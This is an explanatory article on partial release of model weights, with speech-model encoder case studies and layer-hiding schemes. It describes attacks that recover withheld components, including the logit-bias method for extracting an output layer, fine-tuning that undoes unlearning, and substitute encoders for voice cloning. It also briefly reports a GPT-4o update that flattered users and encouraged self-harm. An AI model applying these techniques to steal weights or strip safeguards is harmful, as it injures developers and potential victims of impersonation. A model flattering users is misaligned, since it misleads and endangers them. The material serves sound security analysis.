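# Partial release of model weights and access control by component

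## What a model is made of and what withholding a part means

Partial release of model weights is the practice of publishing some of what an AI model needs to run at full ability and withholding the rest. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it computes. Most developers release either all of a model's weights or none. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and let customers send in requests. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others have released "open-weight" models, whose complete weights anyone can download, run and alter. A developer who chooses partial release might publish everything except one component, a few layers, or a module that holds dangerous knowledge of biology. The developer hopes to give the public most of the benefit while keeping the most important part.

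Whether withholding part of a model works depends on what that part contains and how hard it is for others to obtain it or do without it. Answering both questions requires knowing what a model is made of.

### The parts of a model

The language model gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in full in August 2025, is a convenient example. It is now well behind the frontier, but the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists its dimensions.

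Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of 201,088. The embedding is a table with one row per token, each a list of 2,880 numbers (a vector), and the model first looks up the rows for its input. The vectors then pass in sequence through 36 transformer layers, each with two blocks. In the attention block, each token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it, which is how the model connects a pronoun to its noun. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small conventional neural network, then processes each vector separately. Each block adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it, so a model can often still run, though less well, after someone removes a block. After the final layer, an output layer turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks the next token, appends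 it to the text, and repeats the computation.

Each MLP block in gpt-oss-120b is a "mixture of experts" made up of 128 parallel MLPs. A small router picks four of them for each token, so only 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion weights are active for any given token.

| Component | What it does | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding and output layer | Turns tokens into vectors, and vectors into token scores | 1.16 billion |
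| Attention (36 blocks) | Moves information between tokens | 0.96 billion |
| MLP (36 blocks of 128 experts) | Processes each token's vector | 114.71 billion |

The weights are spread very unevenly across the model's components. One layer holds about 3.2 billion weights, under 3% of the model, and one expert in one layer holds about 25 million. All the attention blocks together hold less than 1%, but without them no token could use information from any other token, and the model would be useless. The share of weights a developer withholds is therefore a poor guide to how much the withholding limits what others can do with the model.

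This model handles only text and uses a design called "decoder-only". Many speech and image systems have both an encoder, which turns a recording or picture into vectors, and a decoder, which generates the output from those vectors. The boundary between them is a natural place to split a model for partial release. For example, a developer can publish a speech model but withhold the encoder that would let it copy a stranger's voice.

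### Changing a finished model

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data. It takes far fewer computing resources than training from scratch, but still a lot for a large model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory needed to fine-tune all of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.25 terabytes.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the usual economy. Take a weight matrix W with *d* rows and *k* columns and leave it alone. Train two thin matrices instead, A with *d* rows and *r* columns and B with *r* rows and *k* columns, and run the model with

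W + AB

in place of W. In gpt-oss-120b, the matrix that forms the attention queries in one layer is 2,880 by 4,096, or 11.8 million weights. With *r* = 8, A has 23,040 weights and B has 32,768. That makes 55,808 in all, about half a percent of the original. A and B together are the adapter, a small file that its owner can store, sell or withhold separately from the model. The secrecy is easy to lose, however. If the owner adds AB into W and publishes the sum, anyone who already has W can subtract it and read off the adapter's whole effect. Adapters also have limits. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, caution that they may lack the capacity to absorb as much as a model learns in its main training.

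Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of another. It requires access to those outputs but not to the original weights. DeepSeek made distilled versions of its reasoning model R1, and Solaiman and colleagues note that the 8-billion-parameter version can run on a personal computer.

### Why publication is final

Developers cannot rescind weights once they have published them, according to a 2024 report on openly available models by the US telecommunications agency NTIA. A hosting site can delete the file, but people who already have it can still share it. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party to send a takedown request to.

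Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast a hosted model with one whose weights are published. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and returned to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to switch. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists measures available to a developer that hosts a model but not to one that publishes it: monitoring use, limiting the rate of use, cutting off an abuser, updating the safeguards and withdrawing the model. Producing a corrected file can also be difficult. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open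 Be Too Open?*, conclude that light fixes such as unlearning, meaning further training to remove a capability, are not robust, and that a lasting patch would probably require retraining.

Deleting the public copies still stops many casual users, and big models need expensive hardware. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of the graphics processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B locally at $200,000 or more in early 2025. But these obstacles also hinder honest researchers, and they do little against a well-funded attacker.

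All of this applies to the published portion of a partly released model. The developer can publish the rest later but cannot take back the first portion on learning that the missing piece is easy to rebuild. A developer who releases part of a model is therefore betting that nobody will invent an attack that recovers the rest.

### Between an API and open weights

The main alternative to publication is an API (application programming interface), through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options in six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access through a website or app, API access, downloadable, and fully open. This gradient has become the standard way to describe release options, but it has no level for a model released with some of its weights withheld.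 A "downloadable" model lacks something that a fully open one has, but the paper's example of the missing part is the training data.

*Democratising AI* (2023) comes closer, listing "downloadable access with some model components withheld" among its middle options. Most later schemes leave this option out. The table of sharing options in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, goes directly from an API that allows fine-tuning to downloadable weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reserves "open-weight" for models that come with complete weights, a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and enough code to run them. By that definition, a model missing any of these parts is not open-weight, though legal definitions of openness differ.

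Partial release is distinct from staged release, which concerns who gets a model and when. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first, over nine months. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese developer Z.AI with the consultancy Concordia AI, describes a recent case. Z.AI let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 first, then opened wider access and an API, and published the full weights once its safety evaluations were complete. A partial release can be one stage in such a sequence, and Casper and colleagues discuss it mainly in that role. The restriction then has to hold for some months. A developer who means to withhold a part permanently needs the restriction to hold for as long as the part is worth having, which is much harder to promise.

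### What the withholding is for

Developers withhold parts of a model to prevent misuse, to protect what they own, and to respect other people's rights over data. In 2023, Solaiman found that developers cited competition and intellectual property, misuse, consent, and privacy as reasons for withholding code, documentation and training sets. Companies often give several of these reasons in one announcement, but whether withholding a part makes sense has to be judged differently for each.

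Roland and colleagues aim to prevent misuse by giving knowledge of virology or hacking only to users with a legitimate need. This aim fails if a dangerous person gets the capability from any source. Making a model hard to attack protects less than it seems to, because only one attacker has to succeed. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for people who couldn't have done the work themselves.

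When a developer withholds part of a model to protect ownership, imperfect protection can be enough. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the developer may be content if copying the withheld part costs a rival more than licensing it.

Data rights often protect someone other than the developer. Zingg and colleagues observe that holders of proprietary data are unlikely to agree to its publication. Some otherwise transparent developers now publish most, but not all, of their training data. Releasing weights raises a related concern, because a model can repeat passages from its training data. The criterion is whether releasing the data, or a component that depends on it, stays within the terms the data's owner agreed to.

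Suppose a company trains a virology module on a publisher's licensed papers and withholds it. A year later, someone else releases an open model that is just as capable in virology. Withholding the module then does almost nothing to prevent misuse. The module has lost some of its value to the company, but nobody has copied it, and the publisher's papers are as safe as before. If instead the published part of the model outputs paragraphs from those papers, the publisher has a grievance even if no user has gained any skill in virology.

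### Two designs

In some partial releases, the published part runs on its own but is less capable. Roland and colleagues' network could be released this way. It has a shared core (embeddings, attention and a large MLP in each layer) and small removable modules for sensitive subjects, and the core still runs as an ordinary language model with every module off. A developer could publish the core and keep the modules. Tse and colleagues count this among the newer ideas for open-weight safety and add that researchers have so far shown it only at small scale. Users get a working model they can run offline and in private, but the developer cannot see how they use it and controls only the extra ability.

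In other releases, the published part does not run without the withheld one. If OpenAI kept the last six layers and the output layer of gpt-oss-120b on its servers, the user's computer would run the first thirty layers, send OpenAI a vector of 2,880 numbers, and wait for the next token before starting again. A 500-token answer would take about 500 exchanges. Casper and colleagues call this split deployment and consider the resulting delay a fundamental handicap. The developer keeps most of the control that an API gives, because every use passes through its servers and it can refuse any request. A related design ties the model to approved hardware. Another publishes the model in encrypted form, so that it accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods for the encrypted design can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, a thousand times fewer than gpt-oss-120b has.

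The designs fail differently. When the published part runs alone, it may already contain more of the withheld ability than its developer thinks, or be able to acquire it quickly. With a split model, someone who rebuilds the missing piece gets the full model, and the developer immediately loses control over that copy.

### How others can obtain a withheld part

An attacker can get around a withheld part in at least five ways: recovering the withheld weights, training a functional replacement, retraining the published part to regain the capability, using another model, or obtaining leaked weights. These require different things from the attacker, and a defence against one may not stop the others.

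Weight recovery means working out the numerical values of the withheld weights. How hard that is depends on what the withheld part computes. If it is a single matrix that takes 2,880 numbers as input, anyone who can see its outputs for 2,880 linearly independent inputs can find every entry by solving linear equations. Attention and MLP blocks are not linear, and no similar method works on a stack of them in general. Casper and colleagues judge that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of small models, and that nobody yet understands how the difficulty grows with the size of the model or the fraction hidden.

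An attacker may not want the original weights, since different weights can compute the same function. For example, reordering the units inside an MLP, along with their connections, changes every matrix but not the function. In functional replacement, the attacker trains a new part to do the withheld part's job, either on recorded inputs and outputs of that part (a form of distillation) or on ordinary data with the published weights held fixed. Even if a developer proves that the original weights cannot be recovered, an attacker might still build a working substitute. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025), which concerns ways of letting people run a model without seeing its true weights, treats weight recovery and abuse through fine-tuning as separate threats, because a user who never learns the original weights may still be able to retrain the version they have.

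In relearning, an attacker fine-tunes the published part until it has the capability itself, without using the withheld part. This is easier when the published part learned the subject and had it suppressed than when it never learned it. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone leading unlearning methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps, and that the best defences last several hundred when outsiders test them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that keeping the material out of the training data is about ten times more resistant. Even so, several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the main obstacle, if there is one, is finding data for the fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues tested their own scheme against an attacker with about half a million tokens of such data, and they expect that anyone with much more could partly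 recover the capability. Some attackers can skip training, because a model with no knowledge of biological threats can still answer questions about them when the user pastes in a suitable textbook or paper.

People can also use another model, and the developer can't prevent that. Bengio and colleagues estimated early in 2026 that the best closed models led the best open ones by less than a year. OpenAI relied on a comparison with existing open models when it released gpt-oss-120b. Its staff fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible, and on most of the biological tests at least one existing open model came close to the result without such fine-tuning. OpenAI was arguing for its own release, but the logic is sound. It is also an argument against withholding, because keeping back a capability that people can download elsewhere protects nobody from misuse, though it may still protect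 the developer's property.

Leaking a model doesn't require any skill in working with it. Stability AI initially offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through hosted access in 2022, and Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later. People can also gain unauthorized access to a model without obtaining its weights. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how a group reached the restricted model, reportedly by guessing its location. A developer can cut off that kind of access afterward but can't take back copied weights.

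As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. A possible case came in October 2026, when Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, suffered two breaches, the second through an outside cloud provider (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, reported that the intruders had accessed incomplete model weights belonging to some customers. An incomplete copy of a wholly closed model may be worth very little, but if the model is partly released, the thief can download the rest.

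## Speech and image models released without one component

Between March 2025 and March 2026, three developers released text-to-speech models that can imitate a stranger's voice from a few seconds of audio, but withheld the component users need to add a new voice. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was first, followed by the Paris research lab Kyutai and then Mistral. The models and the withheld components are all small. These releases are good cases to begin with because the public parts clearly work on their own and outsiders have had time to try to replace the missing ones.

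### How a recording becomes a code

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples. Ten seconds of speech at 24,000 samples per second takes 240,000 numbers to represent perhaps 25 spoken words. Language models perform poorly on lists that long. In *Neural audio codecs*, Volhejn (2025) trained a small model directly on raw samples. The speech it generated was babble in an unsteady voice, and ten seconds of sound took 30 minutes to generate on a high-end graphics processor.

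Speech models work on a compressed form of audio. An encoder turns the recording into a much shorter sequence of codes, the main model reads and writes codes, and a decoder turns the result back into sound. Developers train the encoder and decoder, together called a codec, as a pair, penalising differences between the original recording and the rebuilt one.

Liu, Tacnet and colleagues (2026), in *Voxtral TTS*, give the dimensions of Mistral's version. The encoder produces 12.5 frames per second, each a list of 292 numbers, and then rounds them off. It matches the first 256 numbers to the nearest entry in a learned list of 8,192 and keeps only that entry's position, which is the frame's "semantic" token. Training pushes this token to line up with the words. The encoder rounds each of the other 36 numbers to one of 21 levels, which gives 36 "acoustic" tokens for the finer detail of the sound.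 The data rate is

12.5 × (log₂ 8192 + 36 × log₂ 21) ≈ 2,140 bits per second

and the ten-second clip shrinks to 125 frames of 37 tokens, less than three kilobytes in all.

To speak in a particular voice, the model takes the codes of a reference recording, followed by the text to be read, and generates new codes in that voice frame by frame. The recording works much like an example in a chatbot's prompt, so the model doesn't have to be retrained for a new speaker. Three seconds of recording can be enough.

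Suppose a developer publishes all of a speech model except the encoder, which converts recordings into codes, and includes codes for twenty voices. A user can make any of these voices read any text, but cannot add a neighbour's voice from a recording without a way to convert it into codes. The decoder does not directly help, because it converts codes into sound and has no ready-made inverse.

The withheld encoder contains very little of what makes voice cloning possible. The ability to continue speaking in a stranger's voice is in the main model, which is public. Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) lists 3.4 billion parameters for the main network, 390 million for a second network that produces the acoustic tokens, and 300 million for a codec with two matching halves. The encoder is one of those halves, so it has about 150 million parameters, under 4% of the model. The main threat is therefore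 a substitute encoder, since any converter will work if the public part of the model accepts its codes.

### ByteDance's queue and the outsider's encoder

ByteDance released MegaTTS3 on 22 March 2025, according to its project notes, *MegaTTS 3* (2025). The main network has 450 million parameters and generates speech in Chinese and English. The codec, WaveVAE, turns each second of speech into 25 short lists of numbers, called latents, which serve the same purpose as Voxtral's tokens. A month earlier, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) had presented the underlying method in *MegaTTS 3* as a system for "zero-shot" synthesis, which imitates speakers who were not in the training data. The public package could do this only for speakers whose latents ByteDance supplied.

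ByteDance explains the missing encoder on its model card with the phrase "For security issues" and does not elaborate. As an alternative, academic users could upload clips of up to 24 seconds to a request queue. Once staff had verified that the voices were "free from safety issues", they would post the latents to the same public folder as the rest, which made each approved voice available to everyone. On the card, ByteDance does not explain what made a voice unsafe or how staff could tell whether the speaker had agreed. The queue was a reasonable service for researchers who wanted to run a standard benchmark, but it was not obviously meant for film studios or patients about to lose the ability to speak.

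The restriction also kept researchers from some uses unrelated to impersonation. ByteDance's notes recommend WaveVAE's latents as a training target for other speech models and for converting existing recordings from one voice to another, both of which need an encoder.

In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, twpc, a user of the main model-sharing site Hugging Face, argued that withholding the encoder was inconsistent with open-source principles and that outsiders could help find vulnerabilities if they had it. The second argument applies to software bugs, which can be found and fixed. But if ByteDance was worried about impersonation, as its vetting of voices suggests, the danger is that people would misuse an encoder that works as intended. The complaint about openness is stronger, since ByteDance had put the project under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence while leaving out a component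 that its own paper depends on.

An unofficial version of the missing WaveVAE encoder appeared within about four months. A public demo, *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*, credits it to a pseudonymous developer, ACoderPassBy. Visitors upload a clip, type some text and hear it in the cloned voice. The timing is inferred from sani2024's *MyTTS*, a copy of the demo's files whose history goes back to roughly July 2025, so the encoder is probably at least that old.

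It is unknown how much effort the reconstruction took, because the demo doesn't list the training data, hardware or hours. ByteDance had made the job easier by publishing the decoder and naming the earlier open design that WaveVAE builds on. Nothing suggests that a large organisation is behind the pseudonym. The case is consistent with the judgement of Casper and colleagues that small hidden portions of small models are easy to reconstruct.

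The only assessment of the substitute's quality comes from the demo itself, which describes it as "by no means the best voice cloning solution" but as working "pretty well for some specific use-cases". The demo gives no similarity scores, so it is unknown how closely the substitute matches ByteDance's own encoder. A fraudster may not need a very close match to fool a relative over a bad phone line.

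ByteDance kept control over which voices had official latents, but after the summer of 2025 this affected only people who did not know about the other encoder.

### Kyutai's case for consent

Kyutai released its text-to-speech model in July 2025 with hundreds of ready-made voices, but withheld direct cloning "to prevent abuse". Elsewhere it gives a narrower reason: "To ensure people's voices are only cloned consensually". The two reasons overlap but are not the same, since a parody in a politician's voice may lack the politician's consent without deceiving anyone.

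Kyutai also withheld a different component, the network that computes a voice embedding, a set of numbers, from a ten-second sample. The speech model takes its voice from this embedding, which it uses through its attention blocks while it generates speech. Kyutai's codec, Mimi, is public, including its encoder, so anyone can turn a recording into Mimi codes, but the speech model does not take its voice from those codes.

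Kyutai is unusual in explaining why it withheld a network instead of relying on watermarks, the main alternative. A watermark is an inaudible signal built into synthetic speech that lets software recognise the clip later. Kyutai rejected watermarks because users of an open model can easily switch them off, and because, in its early experiments, encoding the audio with Mimi and decoding it again removed every watermark in use by existing speech models. This reasoning is sound, since a watermark that the lab's own free tool can erase would have offered little protection, while a missing network at least takes some work to replace.

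Withholding the embedding network protects only people whose voices are not in the folder. Kyutai took the folder's voices from existing speech datasets and from performers such as Alba MacKenna, who voiced several characters under a licence that allows reuse. Anyone can make these voices say anything. Kyutai also invites the public to donate voices, and warns in its *Terms of Use* for donors that it "cannot control all potential future uses" and that a donor's voice may end up speaking words the donor never authorised. Donors may later withdraw consent and ask for deletion, but this does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. Donors are therefore consenting to very broad use, and the value of that consent depends on their having read the warning.

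The scheme still makes sense as a way of respecting people's rights over their own voices. Unlike with most speech models, the people whose voices can be cloned are roughly the people who agreed to it.

Kyutai changed its approach in January 2026, when it released Pocket TTS, a model of only 100 million parameters that runs on an ordinary processor. According to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* page, users who run it on their own machines can clone the voice in any audio sample. Kyutai relies on terms of use instead of withholding a component. On the *Pocket TTS* card, it asks users for contact details and forbids cloning without "explicit and lawful consent". It does not explain the change on either page. The 2025 model still comes with its fixed list of voices, but people can now clone voices with the newer one.

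### Mistral's preset voices

Mistral announced Voxtral TTS on 23 March 2026. Customers of its hosted service can record a voice and have the model speak in it. Mistral's model card for the downloadable version, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, lists 20 preset voices and refers anyone who wants another to the company's AI Studio. The public weights lack the encoder, so trying to use another voice with them produces an error message, according to vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide to running the model with the software Mistral recommends.

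Mistral gives no reason for leaving out the component in either the announcement or the model card. The most likely reason is commercial. Mistral charges $0.016 per thousand characters for speech from its service, and voice cloning is one of the service's main attractions. Hosting also has safety benefits, but if impersonation were Mistral's main worry, it would probably have said so, as ByteDance and Kyutai did.

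Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* notes that earlier Voxtral models allowed commercial use, but the text-to-speech model does not. Mistral attributes the stricter terms to the preset voices, which come from datasets licensed only for non-commercial use. That reason would not have applied if Mistral had published the encoder and let users supply their own recordings instead of including preset voices.

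The licence may matter more for ownership than the missing weights do. A company that rebuilt the encoder would still have no right to sell a product based on Voxtral. A licence is unlikely to deter individuals who only want to copy a voice, and a summary on daily.dev reports that outsiders have described a workaround for the missing encoder.

The omission also makes it harder for researchers to verify published results. Liu and colleagues had listeners compare Voxtral with ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, a commercial rival. Listeners preferred Voxtral 58.3% of the time when both models used their standard voices and 68.4% of the time when both cloned a new speaker. The second figure is the one in the abstract, next to the announcement that the weights are available, but those weights cannot clone a new speaker. A researcher who downloads the model can check the first result but has to take the second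 on trust or pay Mistral to run the test.

MiniMax-Music3, a 2026 music generator from the Chinese company MiniMax, appears to follow the same pattern. Its codec rounds in stages, with each stage encoding the error left by the one before. In the discussion thread *RVQ encoder*, a user named arifqai pointed out that MiniMax had supplied the decoder for these codes but apparently not the encoder, and asked whether the encoder would be released. Another user thought they had found it in the download, but then realized that the file held a different encoder. MiniMax did not reply in the thread, so its motive is a guess. It may have been wary of letting users feed in recordings that belong to other people, or it may equally have been protecting a product.

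People do use these limited versions. Hugging Face counted 150,981 downloads of Kyutai's 2025 model in one month and 86,736 of Voxtral, compared with 1,913 of MegaTTS3. Downloads are a rough measure, since one program can fetch the same file many times, but they suggest that many people building voice assistants or audiobook readers are content to choose a voice from a list.

### Chameleon and the output that came back

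Meta's Chameleon, a language model released in 2024, lacked a different kind of component. A codec turns each image into tokens from a fixed list, and one transformer reads and predicts words and image tokens in a single sequence. Meta trained the model to generate both text and images, but the released version could only take images as input and write about them.

Chern, Su and colleagues (2024), in *ANOLE*, restored the missing ability the same year. They reasoned that a model trained on sequences of mixed text and images must already have learned much of what it needs to predict the next image token, and that the gap lay in the output layer. They trained only the part of that layer responsible for image tokens, which has fewer than 40 million parameters, under 0.6% of the seven-billion-parameter model. Training used 5,859 pictures from a public art collection and took about 30 minutes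 on eight A100 graphics processors.

Meta had trained all seven billion parameters on text and images together, and the published weights still contained nearly everything the model had learned about images. The fine-tuning only had to make that knowledge usable for generating images again. Chern and colleagues show generated images of a croissant and a Tokyo street at night, and a model starting from nothing could never have learned what these look like from a few thousand pictures. The paper gives only such examples and no benchmark scores for image quality, so the restored ability may well fall short of that of Meta's internal version.

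This is an unusually easy case of relearning. The speech encoders are different because ByteDance did remove the network that turned sound into latents, so someone had to build a new one. In all these cases, the public weights included the hard part, the knowledge of voices or images, and the developer withheld only the component that handles input or output.

Anole also came without safeguards. Chern and colleagues state that they had not aligned its image output "to ensure safety and harmlessness", and they ask users to be cautious. If Meta had released image generation, it could have tried to train the model to refuse certain requests. Users could have removed that training, but many wouldn't have bothered. Meta instead released a model whose image generation others could easily restore, which left them to decide what the first public version with that ability would refuse to draw.

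### When cloning is free elsewhere

Even if nobody could replace a withheld encoder, withholding it would protect few people in 2026, because an impersonator can use another model. Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS clones a voice from three seconds of audio, and Alibaba published both the models and the codec under the Apache 2.0 licence. In *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*, the programmer Simon Willison describes recording himself reading his website's "about" page and having the model read Alibaba's announcement in his voice, all in a web browser. The larger version is a 4.54-gigabyte download. Willison concluded that voice cloning is now available to "anyone with a GPU" or a browser.

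The American company Zyphra went further with ZONOS2, an eight-billion-parameter model under the same licence. Zyphra's *ZONOS2* announcement demonstrates the model with imitations of Donald Trump, Barack Obama and David Attenborough. Zyphra first trained ZONOS2 for eight passes over more than six million hours of audio with no information about speakers' voices, and added cloning only in a short final phase. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to publish a speech model that cannot clone, because if other models are similar, cloning can be added late, with fairly little extra training, to a model that already speaks well.

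The objection had some force before 2026 too, though how much depended on the language. When Kyutai released its 2025 model, it published scores for how closely several systems matched a reference voice, measured on 15 news articles in English and 15 in French. In English, Kyutai scored 77.1 and Sesame's CSM, which people could already download, scored 82.5, so withholding English cloning denied an impersonator very little. In French, Kyutai scored 78.7 and the next best system, a commercial ElevenLabs model, scored 63.8, so Kyutai was withholding a capability that no other system in its comparison matched. The scores come from Kyutai and from an automatic measure, so they deserve some caution, but they suggest that any claim that voice cloning is already available should be checked for each language.

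If most would-be impersonators are lazy or unskilled, withholding a component could stop many of them, but only when the alternative is harder to use. Qwen3-TTS is easier to use than MegaTTS3. Cloning a voice with it takes a web page and a microphone, while running MegaTTS3 even with its official voices means installing a Python environment and downloading several files by hand. An impersonator who gives up at the first obstacle would abandon MegaTTS3 before ByteDance's withholding of the encoder made any difference.

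Withholding a component sets the default for products that other companies build on the model. An app built on Kyutai's 2025 model has a fixed list of voices, and its users cannot clone anyone's voice unless the app's developer makes an extra effort to add the feature. This seems to be the best practical argument for withholding a component that others offer freely, though it concerns careless misuse by ordinary users and not determined fraud.

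The other defence of withholding is that a developer is responsible for what its own model does, and "someone else would have supplied it" is a poor excuse in most areas of life. Kyutai could truthfully say of its 2025 model that it had not handed out a tool for copying people's voices without their agreement, however many such tools existed. The argument can therefore justify withholding even if the number of victims stays the same. But it has limits, because the people who lose out are mostly honest users who wanted to copy their own voice, or a consenting actor's, on their own computer. It also applies awkwardly to Mistral, which sells the same ability to its customers, so its responsibility lies in how it supervises them.

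Zyphra's demonstration may already show supervision of that kind. For most of the voices, the company sets its own clip beside clips from four rivals, including ElevenLabs. The ElevenLabs clips are missing for Trump and Obama. Zyphra doesn't say why, but a hosted service can refuse to clone particular people, and a refusal to imitate politicians would explain the gap.

The release material from ByteDance, Kyutai and Mistral includes no measure of the misuse their restrictions prevented. ByteDance could have published the number of clips it rejected, and Mistral could publish the number of voices it has refused to clone. Neither figure would be strong evidence of prevented misuse, since a refused applicant can go elsewhere. MegaTTS3 could in principle provide a better test. Its restriction lasted a few months before it failed, so one could compare the number of fraudulent clips made with the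 model before and after. That would require knowing which model made a given clip, and Kyutai found that a single pass through a free codec removes the watermarks that might have identified the model.

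## Language models with a few layers kept closed

A text-only language model is a stack of similar layers. Unlike a speech model, which has an encoder that its developer can leave out, it has no obvious part to withhold, so the developer has to decide which layers to hide. Most research on this choice is about protecting ownership. Suppose a hospital may not send patient records to an outside company, so it wants to run and fine-tune a language model on its own machines. The model's vendor worries that someone will copy the weights. The vendor could put a few layers in secure hardware, an isolated area of a chip that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The hospital could then run and adapt the model without holding a complete copy.

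Secure hardware is too slow to run the whole model. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports slowdowns of up to 50 times. The vendor therefore wants to hide as few layers as possible, but must choose layers that an attacker cannot easily rebuild.

### The output layer

Outsiders can recover the output layer more directly than any other, though it is a tempting layer to keep closed because the model produces no words without it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered this layer from models that OpenAI was then selling, with OpenAI's permission and using only ordinary API access.

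The layer is a matrix W with one row for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary and *h* columns, where *h* is the length of the vectors inside the model. It turns the final vector g into scores:

z = Wg

The vocabulary is much larger than the vectors are long (201,088 against 2,880 in gpt-oss-120b), which lets an attacker partly recover the layer from its outputs. If the attacker sends many prompts and sets the resulting score vectors side by side in a matrix Q, every column of Q is a combination of the same *h* columns of W. The number of independent columns in Q rises with each prompt until it reaches *h*, so the attacker can learn the model's width from where the number stops rising. A standard factorisation of Q, the singular value decomposition, then gives W multiplied by an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix, which the attacker cannot remove without seeing the vectors g.

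OpenAI's API did not return all the scores. It returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token R that would normally have come first. The returned log-probabilities, y, then gave the difference between each boosted token's score and R's:

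zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Repeating this four tokens at a time covers the whole vocabulary.

The attack cost $4 for OpenAI's small model ada and $12 for babbage, and showed that their vectors have 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, finding the width cost about $200 and $800, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. They did not extract it, to keep the weights secure. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One fix that Carlini and colleagues suggest is to let a request use either the bias or the log-probabilities but not both, since having both makes the attack ten times cheaper.

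The attack does little damage to a fully closed model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to the nonlinear layers below the output layer, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. A developer who published everything except the output layer would be much worse off, because an attacker could compute that layer's input for any prompt and solve for its weights exactly.

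### Hiding the last transformer layer or the first

DarkneTZ, a 2020 scheme for small models on personal devices, puts the layers nearest the output in secure hardware. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, tested the same idea on large language models by hiding the last transformer layer. Because this layer is not linear, the best an attacker can hope for is a replacement that functions like it. Huang and colleagues also proposed SOLID, which instead hides the first few layers and opens the rest. They presented it at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025.

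They compared both with a third scheme, SAP, in which the vendor releases the first six layers and keeps the later ones closed. Their version, SAP-DP, also adds random noise to the model's output.

The attacker in these tests knows the architecture of the whole model and all the open weights, and can get the full model's answer to any query. In SOLID, the attacker also sees the vectors that leave the hidden layers, because the open layers need them as input and run on a machine the attacker controls. Only the hidden weights are secret. The attacker builds new layers of the right shape with random weights and trains them in one of three ways. FT-all trains the new layers and the open ones together on the full model's answers. FT-closed uses the same answers but trains only the new layers. SEM trains the new layers, without using the open ones, to reproduce the vectors that come out of the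 hidden layers.

Huang and colleagues measure success with a "distillation ratio". If I is the set of hidden layers,

R(I) = (expected score of the attacker's copy) / (expected score of the original)

A ratio of 100% means the copy performs as well as the original. SOLID selects the smallest I for which R(I) is close to the ratio with every layer hidden. The basic attack used 51,000 examples, half from the training questions for MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and half from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers. The table gives the average ratio over sixteen benchmarks under FT-all.

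| Model | SOLID | SAP-DP | Every layer hidden | Last layer hidden (DarkneTZ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 21.9% | 21.8% | 22.8% | 77.9% |
| Llama2-7B | 25.3% | 24.4% | 25.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5% | 22.4% | 22.8% | 73.7% |
| Phi-2 | 23.9% | 22.3% | 22.4% | 88.9% |

SOLID hides two layers of Llama2-70B. The paper's text gives this as 1.25% of the parameters and its table as 2.50%. The table must be right, since two of 80 layers is 2.5%. The other two attacks gave almost the same results: 22.6% and 22.4% against SOLID, and 78.1% and 77.4% with only the last layer hidden.

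More data helped the attacker substantially only when the last layer was hidden. When Huang and colleagues increased the attack set for Llama2-7B from 51,000 to 500,000 examples, the ratio rose from 86.5% to 96.9% against DarkneTZ, which hides the last layer, but only from 25.3% to 25.8% against SOLID.

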